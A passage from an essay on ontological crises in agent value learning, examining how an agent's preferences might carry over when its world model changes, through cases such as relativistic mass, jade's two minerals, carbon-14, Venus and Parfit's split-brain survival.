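With the first set of counterparts, a ranking by proper mass passes and a ranking by relativistic mass fails, because it puts the moving ball first. With the second set, the ranking by relativistic mass passes and the ranking by proper mass fails, because it puts the moving ball last. Each ranking passes when the agent uses the same quantity to find the counterparts, so the agent can't use the test to choose between the two rankings.

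The agent could accept Field's conclusion and prefer one ball to another only when it has more of both quantities. It could then rank balls at rest, but not some pairs of slow and fast ones. This response is reasonable, but it fails the test with the first set of counterparts, because the agent used to prefer the 10 kg ball to the moving one and now can't compare them.

Kuhn thought that Newton's "mass" referred to neither of the Einsteinian quantities, m and M, since Newtonian mass is conserved and Einsteinian mass can turn into energy. Norton replies that both theories give the moon the same mass and nearly identical laws at low speeds, so both describe the same property of the moon. This is convincing for the moon, but it doesn't help with the fast ball, because the moon moves too slowly for the difference between m and M to matter. Rivat's rule doesn't help with the ball either, because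 Newton's theory is accurate only at low speeds, where m and M agree.

Physicists' usage favours proper mass. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, quotes a translated letter in which Einstein wrote that it is "not proper" to speak of M as the mass of a moving body. But how physicists decide to use a word doesn't show what the agent wanted. Pärnpuu considers cases like this the hardest kind of ontological crisis, because neither logic nor more observations seem enough to resolve them.

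### Whether choosing counterparts is choosing values

Nearly any ranking can pass the test until someone chooses which situations in the new model count as the old ones. After that choice, the test fixes how the agent must rank these counterparts, so a critic could say that whoever makes the choice has already decided what the agent will value.

Arbital illustrates the worry with chimpanzees. People care about persons, then learn that minds consist of parts, some of which chimpanzees share. If they redefine "person" as a certain arrangement of brain regions and abilities, they implicitly decide whether to care about chimpanzees as persons.

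Thomas Colthurst replied to de Blanc in 2013 that an agent rarely has to construct a map between its models, because the evidence for the new model almost always suggests one. Special relativity, for example, limited speeds to that of light, but it also explained how to combine velocities and how acceleration changes them. Suppose a rocket's crew feel a steady acceleration of 1 g for a year by their own clock. By Newton's theory, they reach 1.03 times the speed of light. Relativity replaces a Newtonian speed of aT, where a is the acceleration and T the time, with

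v = c · tanh(aT/c)

which comes to 0.77c. The formula gives every Newtonian speed a relativistic counterpart without mentioning what anyone values.

The reply is even stronger for carbon. Physicists found out how many protons carbon has by experimenting on samples that chemists already called carbon. If nuclear physics had no connection with charcoal and diamonds, experiments on them couldn't have supported it. Lewis drew on a similar connection in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, where he defined a new theory's terms using terms people already understood.

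Colthurst's point also suggests checking whether a match is independent of values by asking if people with opposite preferences would accept it on the same evidence. A jeweller and someone who hates diamonds can agree that diamonds are made of atoms with six protons. A nurse and a torturer can agree that high firing rates go with agony, and only someone who already wanted high firing rates would have a reason to match them with comfort instead.

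But a new theory can allow more than one map. If the rocket accelerates for a year by clocks at home, it reaches 0.72c instead of 0.77c. Both calculations are correct, and relativity doesn't specify which speed corresponds to Newton's 1.03c. An agent that prefers higher speeds can use either formula, because both results rise with the Newtonian speed. The agent that wants mass has to choose between its two maps, and the evidence for relativity supports both equally.

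A machine's new model, like the programs AIXI uses to predict webcam input, may also lack the connections that human theories have. One commenter on Arbital's page is less worried and suggests that an agent could relearn what a programmer is under the new physics through whatever mechanism it first used. That seems plausible if the mechanism relies on something that survives the change, such as labelled examples, but it would not work if the mechanism was a definition in terms of the old model's atoms.

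### What would settle the matter

Experiments could show whether a matching rule is reliable. Arbital outlines a toy problem in which an agent learns a causal model of a simple environment and has a goal about the cause of the cause of what it observes. Researchers write a program that finds this cause in the agent's model. They then give the agent information that changes the model, and check whether the agent smoothly updates what it is aiming for. They could also repeat the experiment with the agent's preferences reversed. A rule that kept finding the right cause in both versions would deserve some trust in cases like carbon, where people agree about the answer.

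The experiments wouldn't help where people disagree about the answer. If a rule returns several matches, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers instead of averaging over the matches as if it were merely uncertain which was the true one. This is good advice when the programmers had one match in mind. But a programmer who believed in Newton's physics and asked for as much mass as possible had no preference between proper and relativistic mass, and will have to form one if the agent asks which to maximise.

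## When one old situation turns out to be several

In 1863, the French mineralogist Alexis Damour showed that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a collector preferred jade to amber before she heard about this. "A piece of jade" now has two counterparts. Unlike the believer in Newton's "mass", she has no reason to choose between them, since some pieces of jade are jadeite and the others are nephrite. But if she likes one mineral more than the other, it isn't obvious what would count as still preferring jade to amber.

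### Three ways to read the test

The order-preservation test compares one counterpart with another, so it needs a rule for comparing groups when an old situation has several counterparts, or parts. Suppose the agent used to rank a above b. On the all-parts reading, every part of a must rank above every part of b. On the average reading, the weighted average utility of a's parts must be higher than that of b's. On the typical reading, the most common part of a must rank above the most common part of b.

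Suppose the collector values amber at 4 and, once she can tell jadeite from nephrite, values jadeite at 10 and nephrite at 0. Whether she passes the test depends on how the test is interpreted and on how much of the world's jade is jadeite.

| Share of jadeite | Average value of jade | All parts beat amber | Average beats amber | Typical part beats amber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
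| 0.5 | 5 | No | Yes | Neither part is typical |
| 0.45 | 4.5 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 3 | No | No | No |

She always fails on the all-parts reading, because nephrite is worth less than amber however rare it is. On the average reading she passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.3.

The typical reading can also be the more lenient one. If nine tenths of jade were worth 5 to her and the rest were poisonous and worth −100, she would still prefer typical jade to amber, but the average value of jade would be −5.5. The typical reading fits how people talk, since someone who says she prefers dogs to cats doesn't take it back when she meets a vicious dog. But it is a bad guide for an agent that has to handle whatever piece it picks up, including a poisonous one.

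The all-parts reading is the average reading for an agent that knows nothing about the weights. An average can't fall below the worst part or rise above the best one, so if every part of a beats every part of b, then a beats b on average whatever the weights. But if some part of a fails to beat some part of b, then a doesn't beat b on average when all the weight is on those two parts.

That caution restricts the collector's new preferences. She can't rank amber, or anything else she used to rank strictly above or below jade, between nephrite and jadeite. If she had ranked a thousand kinds of stone, she could hardly prefer one kind of jade to the other at all. The reading also has to leave out ties. Jade ties with itself, so if tied situations needed tied parts, she would have to value all jade equally.

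### Jeffrey's averaging rule

The average reading needs weights, and Richard Jeffrey's decision theory supplies them. Jeffrey gives a value, or desirability, to propositions such as "I own a piece of jade." If p₁, …, pₙ are mutually exclusive ways for a proposition p to be true, and they cover every way it could be true, then

Des(p) = P(p₁ | p) Des(p₁) + … + P(pₙ | p) Des(pₙ)

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability that p is true in the first way, given that it is true at all.

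Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, applies the rule to "a refreshing swim with friends", which Savage had used as an example of an outcome. Broome points out that the swimmer might get cramp, and that a swimmer with cramp might drown. To add some numbers, suppose a swim without cramp is worth 10, cramp without drowning −5 and drowning −10,000. If a swimmer with cramp has a 1 per cent chance of drowning, then getting cramp is worth

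0.99 × (−5) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −104.95

If the chance of cramp is also 1 per cent, the swim is worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−104.95) ≈ 8.85

In the version of the theory that Ethan Bolker axiomatised, every proposition divides into more specific ones, so this splitting can go on for ever. The value of every outcome therefore depends on the agent's beliefs about how it might turn out. A piece of jade was always something like a gamble, although the collector didn't know it.

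Savage's theory would need two outcomes in place of "a piece of jade", just as the farmer needed one for seed in rain and another for seed in dry weather. But Savage also assumes that the agent can rank every way of assigning outcomes to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, the agent must rank an act that leads to it when the weather is cold. Finer outcomes produce more of these impossible acts. Jeffrey's theory needs none of them, and it lets the agent value both coarse and fine descriptions.

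It does require that no proposition be better than all the ways it could be true, or worse than all of them. The collector can't keep valuing jade at 5 if she values both minerals at 6.

The weights have to come from the new model because the old one drew no distinction between the minerals. Nor can the collector choose weights that make her pass. In a gamble, Broome notes, a theorist can attach any probability to any outcome, and can even make tomorrow's weather depend on a coin toss. The parts of a proposition keep the probabilities the agent actually gives them. (In many-worlds quantum mechanics, where one future becomes many branches, philosophers dispute what the weights are.)

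An observer couldn't recover the weights from the collector's new ranking alone, either. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, preferences in Jeffrey's theory normally fit a whole family of probabilities and utilities, even after the zero and unit of utility are fixed. If she thinks half of jade is jadeite, the collector values jade at 5 and amber at 4. She would rank everything the same way if she thought three quarters of jade was jadeite and valued jade at 7.5 and amber at 6.67, provided her other probabilities and utilities shifted to match. So the agent has to take the weights from its beliefs in the new model, because its preferences don't determine them.

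Those beliefs can change as the collector learns more history. Chinese craftsmen carved nephrite for thousands of years before Burmese jadeite reached them in quantity, so on learning this she may revise the share of jadeite from 0.5 to 0.3. Jade then falls from 5 to 3, below amber, and she fails the test on the average reading even though she likes each mineral as much as before. She is like the man who learns that his bottle holds petrol. She could keep jade at 5 by raising nephrite from 0 to about 2.9, but then her liking for nephrite would depend on how much of it other people had carved.

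It seems more sensible to use the old value of jade only once, when she first assigns values to the two minerals, and then let the ranking of jade and amber change with the evidence. Even then, the new model's probabilities may be the wrong weights. If all the jade she had handled was nephrite, the 5 she gave jade was presumably her value for nephrite, however common jadeite is elsewhere.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, an essay on LessWrong, recommends Jeffrey's approach partly because it doesn't start from a complete physical description of the world. An agent can have beliefs about chairs as directly as about quarks, and its values only have to stay consistent when it breaks an event into smaller ones. This suits the collector, who can keep her value for jade and add values for the minerals. But a reviewer of the essay thinks it offers at most a hint of a solution to ontological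 crises, because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions or how observations change the desirability of those propositions.

Jade shows how much remains open. If half of it is jadeite, the values j and n of jadeite and nephrite must satisfy

0.5j + 0.5n = 5

which allows 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10.

### Ten positions become a hundred

An agent could fill this gap by giving every part the old value, as a pull-back does when the translation map is definite, and often that is right. Pärnpuu discusses multiple realizability, in which one higher-level kind corresponds to many lower-level ones. Two people burned by the same heat may have different patterns of brain activity, but we would want an agent to recognise that both are in pain. No single bridge law identifies pain with one pattern, so the agent needs a list of patterns, and it would be odd for it to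 care about the differences between them.

Thomas Colthurst thought equal values were usually wrong. In his example, a robot believes it is on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and position x has utility x. It then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious translation map divides the new number by ten and drops the remainder, so positions 30 to 39 all correspond to old position 3. The pull-back is a staircase that is flat for ten positions and then jumps by one point, a distortion engineers call aliasing.

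If the robot loses a hundredth of a point for each step, it will walk to position 90 and stop, nine steps short of the end. It used to want to be as far along the line as possible, so Colthurst doubts that the staircase function is what it really wants. He suggests a smooth function such as x/10 instead.

The test can't distinguish between the two functions. Both rank every position from 40 to 49 above every position from 30 to 39, so both pass on the all-parts reading, and therefore on the average reading too.

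Colthurst proposes choosing between such functions with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible utility function before looking at the old one. The robot picks the most probable function whose average over the new positions in each old cell equals the old utility. The average of his own candidate, x/10, is too high by 0.45 in every cell. Over positions 30 to 39, for example, it is 3.45 instead of 3. Subtracting 0.45 from the function meets the condition exactly and doesn't change how the robot ranks positions or gambles.

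| New position | Staircase | x/10 | x/10 − 0.45 | Mixed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| 39 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| 40 | 4 | 4 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 99 | 9 | 9.9 | 9.45 | 9 |
| Average of 30 to 39 | 3 | 3.45 | 3 | 3 |

The last column is based on a reply to Colthurst, in which a reader pointed out that de Blanc lets the translation map be uncertain, so its probabilities can change gradually from one position to the next and the pull-back need not jump. For example, a map could match position 39 with old position 3 with probability 0.55 and with old position 4 with probability 0.45, which gives an average of 3.45. Mixing neighbouring cells like this reproduces x/10 − 0.45 almost everywhere.

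It fails at the two ends, because no mixture of old utilities can be lower than 0 or higher than 9. Positions 95 to 99 all get 9, so the robot now stops four steps short. De Blanc's method also chooses the map by how well the two models simulate each other, and the best map by that measure need not be smooth. The reply therefore shows only that pull-backs can avoid staircases.

Colthurst's average gives all ten positions in a cell equal weight, whereas Jeffrey's would weight each position by its probability. Suppose the robot is nearly always at position 39 when it is in old cell 3, and at position 40 when it is in old cell 4. Under x/10 − 0.45, the two cells are worth about 3.45 and 3.55. Cell 4 still ranks higher, but the difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.1, which could reverse the robot's choice between gambles.

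Colthurst calls the source of the prior "meta-preferences", meaning preferences about which utility functions to have. He admits that this is only a name, and gives three examples.

A function is smooth if it assigns similar values to positions the robot can easily move between. One could measure this by squaring the difference in utility at each step and adding the squares, so that a lower total means a smoother function. The staircase has nine jumps of 1, for a total of 9, while the straight line has 99 steps of 0.1, for a total of 0.99. A curve that flattens a little towards both ends has a slightly lower total than the straight line and can still meet the condition on averages, so the straight line isn't quite the smoothest option by this measure.

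Simplicity favours functions that a short, fast program can compute, so it would probably favour the straight line again. Symmetry favours functions that give two situations the same value if swapping them doesn't change how the robot's actions work. If a new model split each position into two mirror images that behaved identically, symmetry would favour giving both images the old position's value.

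These are reasonable preferences for a robot on a line, but they don't follow from its old utility function. Colthurst thinks that a designer has to supply good meta-preferences as well as good preferences, and that mathematics can give only limited help. He complains that evolution gave him a desire for sugar and a fear of spiders, but no adequate way to translate either into a world of quantum wave functions.

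### Carbon-14 and the chimpanzee

The average reading constrains common parts much more than rare ones. Suppose an old situation had utility u, and a part with probability w has the new value x. The remaining parts must then average

y = (u − wx) / (1 − w)

If w is tiny, y stays close to u for almost any x.

Arbital's diamond-seeking agent faces this problem when it learns about neutrons. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but a few have eight. These carbon-14 atoms form the same chemical bonds but are slightly heavier, and the agent has to decide whether they count as carbon. Suppose it used to value each carbon atom in a diamond at 1, and one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, roughly as in atmospheric carbon.

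| Value of a carbon-14 atom | Average value of other carbon atoms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.000000000001 |
| −1,000,000 | 1.000001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

All four rows keep the average at exactly 1, so the agent ranks ordinary diamonds as before. But the agent in the last row would build nuclear reactors to make carbon-14, and the one in the third row might search its diamonds for stray atoms. Once an agent can manufacture the rare isotope, that isotope's weight in the average is no longer tiny. For the agent that gives carbon-14 a negative value, a diamond with more than about one such atom in a million is worse than no diamond.

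The typical reading ignores carbon-14 altogether. The all-parts reading, by contrast, decides the question completely. Let x be the value of a carbon-14 atom and y the value of any other carbon atom, and suppose the agent always preferred more diamond to less. Then n + 1 atoms of carbon-14 must beat n ordinary atoms, and n + 1 ordinary atoms must beat n atoms of carbon-14:

(n + 1)x > ny and (n + 1)y > nx

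Both inequalities can hold for every n only if x = y. This answer seems sensible for carbon, but it comes from requiring that no new distinction change an old ranking. Anyone who uses the all-parts reading has already assumed that such distinctions don't matter.

Arbital considers the agent's question exactly analogous to whether chimpanzees count as persons, since they can plan and feel empathy but have no recursive language. Suppose someone's old model had a single category for creatures with minds like ours, covering about 8 billion humans and 250,000 chimpanzees. If the person decides chimpanzees count for nothing, the average value of a human has to rise by only 0.003 per cent to compensate. If the old category never covered chimpanzees, they have no weight in the average. Either way, preserving the old ranking gives almost no guidance on whether people may experiment on chimpanzees.

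Meta-preferences would produce an answer, but they could favour either side. A preference for simplicity could support either "has six protons" or "has six protons and six neutrons", since both rules are simple. A preference for smoothness might place chimpanzees close to humans if the designer measures similarity by brains, or far from them if by language. Choosing the measure requires a new judgement about what matters.

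Arbital suggests separating this judgement from the rest of the translation problem. Researchers could first ask how an agent should redefine carbon if carbon-12 were the only isotope, or how it could at least ensure that its definition includes carbon-12. They could then ask how it should recognise borderline cases and refer them to its programmers. An agent built this way could make ordinary diamonds while the programmers decided about carbon-14.

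## When the new model removes a distinction the agent cared about

Greek astronomers had separate names for the evening star and the morning star before they realised that both were Venus. Suppose a stargazer who thinks they are two stars would rather visit the evening star than the Moon, and the Moon than the morning star. When she learns that they are one planet, she can't keep her old ranking, whatever value she gives to Venus.

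### Why no new ranking can pass

Suppose an agent strictly preferred a to b, and both have the same counterpart z in the new model. Because the preference was strict, b ≽ a was false. The order-preservation test requires that

b ≽ a exactly when c(b) ≽′ c(a).

Both counterparts are z, so the right-hand side is z ≽′ z, which is true under any assignment of utilities in the new model because anything is at least as good as itself. The test therefore requires b ≽ a to have been true.

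Giving up this one comparison may not let the agent keep the rest. Suppose it preferred a to b and b to d, and the new model merges a and d into z while b has a separate counterpart y. Keeping the first preference requires ranking z strictly above y, and keeping the second requires ranking y strictly above z. For the stargazer, Venus would have to rank both above and below the Moon.

She also loses at least one preference for each place she ranked between the two stars, such as the Moon. If she ranks Venus above the Moon, she loses her preference for the Moon over the morning star. If she ranks Venus below the Moon, she loses her preference for the evening star over the Moon, and if she ranks them equally, she loses both. With n places between the stars, she loses at least n + 1 comparisons, counting the one between the stars themselves. Places she ranked above the evening star or below the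 morning star can keep their positions.

Even when no single place ranks between the merged ones, a gamble can. A coin toss between her favourite destination and her least favourite may be worth less than the evening star and more than the morning star, which creates the same problem as the Moon. If the evening star was worth 10 to her and the morning star 2, any value for Venus differs from one of them by at least 4. The earlier bound on approximate translations then protects a preference only when the two options differed in value by more than 8, which is the full difference in value between the stars.

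### Four responses

The stargazer can become indifferent between the two stars and give Venus a single value, such as 6. She keeps her ranking of all the other places, but she has to decide where Venus belongs among them, and any value from 2 to 10 is consistent with her old ranking.

She could also keep her entire old ranking. She would still rather visit the evening star than the morning star in a universe that had both, although she no longer thinks she lives in one. In a similar case, Richard Ngo's essay *Science-informed normativity* treats it as irrational to keep valuing people's souls after ceasing to think souls are a meaningful concept. Kosoy's reward functions would exclude such a preference if no experiment could detect the difference. The stargazer's preference seems harmless as long as it never affects what she does.

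A third possibility is to move the preference to a real distinction that used to accompany the old one. If she liked the evening star because she watched it on warm evenings, she can now prefer watching Venus at dusk to watching it at dawn. This preserves many of her old choices and gives her a reason for them, but she has to know what she liked about the evening star.

People who start with the same value may carry it into a new world model in different ways. *Science-informed normativity* describes two people who make sacrifices to avoid coercing others. Both come to think of a person as a collection of parts with their own aims, which makes forcing yourself harder to distinguish from forcing someone else. One still objects only to coercing other people. The other decides that internal coercion is bad too, and lets the moral part of himself coerce the other parts less.

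Finally, she can weaken the test so that it covers only the distinctions that survive. Venus must rank above any place that both stars ranked above, and below any place that both ranked below. More generally, z must rank strictly above y if every old situation that merged into z ranked strictly above every old situation that merged into y. An agent can always pass this test by giving each merged case a utility between those of its worst and best old versions. The test still leaves the stargazer free to rank Venus above or below the Moon.

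### Two bells at the same moment

Suppose an agent wants bells on two distant space stations to ring at the same moment. If it moves from Newton's physics to relativity, it finds several candidates for "the same moment" and has to choose one, as it did with "mass". Situations the agent used to distinguish merge more clearly if it starts with Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, which came before Einstein's. In Lorentz's theory, clocks at rest in an invisible ether show the true time. Moving clocks slow down and moving objects shrink just enough that no experiment can detect motion through the ether. Einstein's special relativity makes the same predictions with no ether and no true time.

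The stations are ten light-minutes apart, don't move relative to each other, and have used light signals to synchronise their clocks. The western bell rings at noon. If the stations are moving east through the ether at speed v, and the eastern bell rings g minutes after noon by its own clock, then in true time it rings later than the western bell by

(g + vL/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where L is the distance between the stations. A negative result means that the eastern bell rings first. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, vL/c² is six minutes, so setting the eastern bell six minutes early makes the two ring together in true time.

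| Motion through the ether | Eastern bell set for | True time between the bells | Old utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Noon | 0 | 1 |
| East at 0.6c | Noon | 7.5 minutes | 0 |
| None | 11:54 | 6 minutes | 0 |
| East at 0.6c | 11:54 | 0 | 1 |

In relativity, the first two rows describe one situation and the last two describe another. Each new situation combines an old one worth 1 with an old one worth 0, so the agent can't pass the original test. The weakened test doesn't favour either setting. If the agent valued a broken bell at −1, the weakened test would still require both settings to rank above a broken bell.

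The agent could move its preference to what the station clocks show and set both bells for noon. Pärnpuu, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, holds that the concepts of Newton's and Einstein's theories have no logical relation and that only shared empirical knowledge connects them. Lorentz's and Einstein's theories predict the same clock readings, so these are an obvious candidate for that shared knowledge. But clocks on a ship flying west past the stations at 0.6c would show the bells ringing together if the agent set the eastern bell for 11:54, so it has to decide whether the station's clocks or the ship's matter. If the ship moved at the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the disagreement would be only about 0.06 seconds.

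If the bells ring less than ten minutes apart by the station clocks, no signal from one could reach the other before the other rings, and this is true no matter whose clocks are used. An agent that wanted the bells to be independent of each other can keep that preference, and will like both settings equally. If it wanted people on the two stations to remember their dead together, the station clocks seem the right choice. If it wanted true simultaneity for its own sake, neither independence nor agreement by the station clocks is what it wanted.

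Such an agent might keep its preference and expect it to have no effect on its choices. But suppose the agent gives Lorentz's theory a probability of one in a billion and thinks that, if the theory is true, the stations are more likely to be at rest in the ether than moving at 0.6c. It will then set the eastern bell for noon, because the old preference gives that setting a very slightly higher expected utility and nothing else distinguishes the two settings. The preference has no effect only if the agent is completely certain of relativity or thinks both motions equally likely.

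### Survival without a further fact

An agent can give up the idea that a bell has a true time without much trouble, but most people care a great deal about whether a future person will be them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. The two people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, both have his memories and character. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm insisted that "Will I be Lefty?" would have a definite yes-or-no answer. On this view, personal identity is a further fact beyond the facts about brains, bodies and minds.

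Parfit rejects the further fact. Lefty and Righty are related to him in the same way, so he sees nothing that could make him one of them and not the other. He says that his being Lefty, his being Righty and his being neither are "merely different descriptions of the same outcome". He thinks "neither" is the best description, but denies that the other two describe other possible outcomes.

Suppose an egoist used to value being Lefty at 10, an ordinary life at 6 and being neither at 0. These outcomes behave like the stargazer's stars. The new model treats division as a single outcome, which the old ranking puts both above and below an ordinary life. Parfit thinks division is about as good as ordinary survival. The person who divides has a relation to each resulting person that contains everything survival requires, and the only reason it isn't identity is that it holds twice. As Parfit writes,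 "Two does not equal zero." Division could even be better for someone who wants to be both a novelist and a philosopher, since Lefty could take one career and Righty the other. A critic could object that this person's ambition was to write the novels himself. Parfit replies that the objection assumes there is a real question about which of the two he will be.

The same merger affects ordinary life. Parfit calls the psychological connections and continuity between a person now and a person later Relation R, provided that they have the right kind of cause. Someone who believed in the further fact could distinguish a future person who has Relation R to them and is them from one who has Relation R to them but is someone else. Parfit's model has no such distinction. Suppose this believer cared about pain tomorrow as follows:

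| Who will be in pain | Old utility | Extreme Claim | Moderate Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with Relation R, plus the further fact | −10 | −1 | −10 |
| Five strangers | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Someone with Relation R, without the further fact | −1 | −1 | −10 |

What Parfit calls the Extreme Claim is that without the further fact, people have no reason for special concern about their own futures. A person's pain tomorrow then matters to them only as much as one stranger's, so they should accept it to spare five strangers. The Moderate Claim is that Relation R is itself a reason for special concern. The last column shows a strong version of the Moderate Claim, under which the person should let the strangers suffer.

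Parfit considers both claims defensible and knows of no argument that refutes either. He had once compared the further fact to the sun and psychological continuity to the moon in a daytime sky, which may be brighter than anything else once the sun sets. But he concedes that Richard Swinburne, who believed in the further fact and thought continuity alone had no value, could reply that night is not day. Parfit also rejects the argument that, since people have reasons to care specially about their children without being identical to them, Relation R may provide such a reason too. A defender of the Extreme Claim can ask why anyone should care now about what will happen to their children later, which raises the original question again.

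Each claim gives the merged case the value of one of its old versions. Both claims pass the order-preservation test if we take the counterpart of ordinary survival from the version whose value the claim uses and ignore the other, so the test can't settle which is right. Yudkowsky's rescue principle favours the Moderate Claim, because people always cared about the lives they were actually living, whatever those lives consisted of. The rule that a correction must follow from the agent's old utilities favours the Extreme Claim, because the believer had already assigned −1 to Relation R without the further fact. That low value isn't absurd, since Parfit describes someone who expects to be Righty and hopes that Lefty will die soon, because Lefty would interfere with the love between Righty and the woman they both love.

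Accepting the Moderate Claim can also change rankings that the merger did not affect. If identity is all or nothing, a day of pain tomorrow and a day of pain in forty years both happen fully to you, and the self-interest theory that Parfit criticises requires equal concern for both. But psychological connections usually weaken over time, and Parfit argues that you can therefore rationally care less about the later pain. Someone who does no longer ranks the two pains equally, and so fails the test on a comparison that could have been preserved.

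*Science-informed normativity* applies Parfit's view to an egoist who cares only about their own pleasure. Once they see identity as a matter of degree, a reasonable egoist starts to value the experiences of people who are "partially them", whom they used to ignore. Their values move closer to those of a utilitarian, who has little to revise because they already care about everyone's pleasure.

The philosopher Mark Johnston doubts that ordinary concern ever needed the further fact. He thinks people are justified in caring about themselves, even without a metaphysical theory of what they are, at least until someone gives them a reason not to. In *Reasons and reductionism* (1992), he accepts that many boundaries in everyday life follow practical concerns rather than the basic structure of the world. If those concerns survive criticism, he thinks the boundaries are as "deep" as anything gets.

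If Johnston is right, the table misdescribes most people, who valued their own survival and held the further fact at most as a theory about it. Discarding the theory then removes nothing they cared about. Bělohrad (2014) disagrees with Johnston in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, arguing that such concerns need a metaphysical justification.

Johnston's reply seems right about people who have never considered the further fact. It is less convincing for those who have thought about replicas and still care about the further fact. Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel, who imagines that a machine will destroy his brain and produce a perfect copy of him. Nagel says he will not survive the night, and prepares to die. Parfit suspected that he would hesitate before using such a machine, as people feel afraid at the top of a skyscraper even when they know they are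 safe. But someone who would pay to avoid the machine even after reflection seems to have a preference that Parfit's model can't express.

### Things that aren't fundamental and things that don't exist

A reader who replied to Dai's story about the robot argued that it is much harder to learn that something in your world model isn't real than to learn that it isn't fundamental. If apples are real, they can be described in terms of more basic things, so a utility function that includes apples can in principle be translated, whereas a term for something unreal has nothing to refer to. Yet the reader thought that people who lose their faith in God do manage this harder change.

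Dai asked whether anyone had completed even the supposedly easy kind of translation. It is unclear whether an apple carved from marble, or one in a virtual reality, counts as an apple. People can usually ignore such questions about apples, but they can't ignore them about pain if their values depend on what counts as pain.

After learning that apples consist of atoms, an agent can still distinguish a table with an apple on it from an empty one. It only has to decide about borderline cases such as the marble apple. But two situations have the same counterpart in the new model if they differed only in something that model leaves out, as the bells differed only in their motion through the ether.

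Parfit thinks persons are real but not fundamental, and that the further fact doesn't exist at all. He compares persons to nations and political parties. If a party splits into two rival parties, we can know everything that happened without knowing whether the original party still exists. Johnston in effect replies that people cared about persons and never about the further fact.

However, a missing object doesn't always make situations merge. Pärnpuu mentions an agent whose goal is to find its owner's sister, but the owner has no sister. The agent can still represent a world where she exists and rank finding her above not finding her. But it can't find her in the real world, so if it wants nothing else, it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

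### The believer who put the gods first

Another of Dai's readers suggested that removing the gods from the world model could have a dramatic effect even when the old ranking remains intact. For example, a believer might put avoiding the gods' displeasure before everything else, and consider human welfare only when choosing between actions that are equally likely to displease them.

The agent prefers a good harvest to a poor one if the gods are pleased either way, but she would accept the poor harvest to avoid even the slightest extra chance of angering them. If one action has a 30 per cent chance of angering the gods, and another has a 30.0001 per cent chance but would end a famine, she chooses the first. Her ranking violates continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Two actions very rarely have exactly the same chance of angering the gods, so her views about famine almost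 never affect what she does.

If she becomes certain that there are no gods, every action is equally likely to displease them, so she chooses by welfare alone. If her old model had included godless worlds, she would have ranked those worlds by welfare alone too. She therefore passes the order-preservation test without changing any ranking, even though her preferences about welfare used to have almost no influence on her actions and now determine all of them.

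If her new model can't represent gods at all, some of her old situations merge. She used to rank four situations in this order, from best to worst:

1. gods pleased, people fed
2. gods pleased, people hungry
3. gods angry, people fed
4. gods angry, people hungry

The new model has only "people fed" and "people hungry". The weakened test doesn't rank them, because she preferred hungry people with pleased gods to fed people with angry gods. But she preferred people to be fed whichever mood the gods were in. A test that compared old situations only when the gods were in the same mood would preserve this preference. The same method doesn't help with the bells, because noon was the better setting if the stations were at rest and the worse one if they were moving.

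Dai doubted that anybody has such a ranking, since religious people often do things they believe God has forbidden. The reader suggested that a former believer could still do what God would want if God existed, which would make no less sense than taking a fictional character as a role model. Dai also pointed out that a Bayesian can't give God's existence a probability of exactly zero. A believer who did have this ranking might therefore not change at all. If she gave the gods even a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing, she would keep trying to please them and still let the famine continue.

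## Whether agreement on past choices settles new ones

Even if each old situation has its own single counterpart in the new model, so that the agent keeps its whole ranking, the new model will usually contain situations the agent has never ranked, such as the happy woman's trip at 80 per cent of the speed of light. How far the old ranking constrains how the agent ranks these depends on what else it can assume.

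### Counting the rankings that pass

An agent has a strict ranking of four old situations, and its new model adds two more. The first new situation can go above all four, below all four or into one of the three gaps, which makes five places. The second can then go into any of six. So 5 × 6 = 30 strict rankings of the six situations pass the order-preservation test. In general, a strict ranking of m old situations extends to N situations in

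N! / m!

ways, because only one in m! of the possible orders has the old situations in the right sequence. With ten new situations instead of two, the number is about 3.6 billion. Even with two, it rises from 30 to 91 if the new situations may tie with each other or with old ones.

The 30 rankings agree only on the old comparisons. They split evenly on whether the first new situation ranks above or below the second, and six place the first new situation above every situation the agent already knew.

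Including gambles in the test fixes the spacing of the old utilities, but each new outcome still adds one number that the agent can choose freely. The coin-collecting robot's value of 2 for a coin behind the radiator was one such number.

### Replaying old behaviour

In 2015, Armstrong suggested that an agent could learn more from its past by applying inverse reinforcement learning to itself. This family of methods infers what an agent wants from how it behaves, and researchers usually apply it to people or other machines. Armstrong imagined an agent that hoards diamonds and believes something like ancient Greek science. When it learns quantum physics, it no longer knows what a diamond is. It could then replay its old behaviour and work out which utility function, defined over a quantum world, would explain what it did.

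Armstrong thought that preserving past preference orderings would at least guarantee similar behaviour in similar circumstances. That would be useful, but it doesn't cover new kinds of choices. He acknowledged that an agent has far more options once it understands quantum physics. It might be able to press charcoal into diamond, for example, which is unlike any choice it faced in its years of collecting.

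A reader objected that the proposal only moves the problem of matching the two models elsewhere. The old agent's mistakes were strangely correlated because they all came from the same false picture of the world. To explain them, the agent would need an account of its old model and of how that model relates to its goals in the new one.

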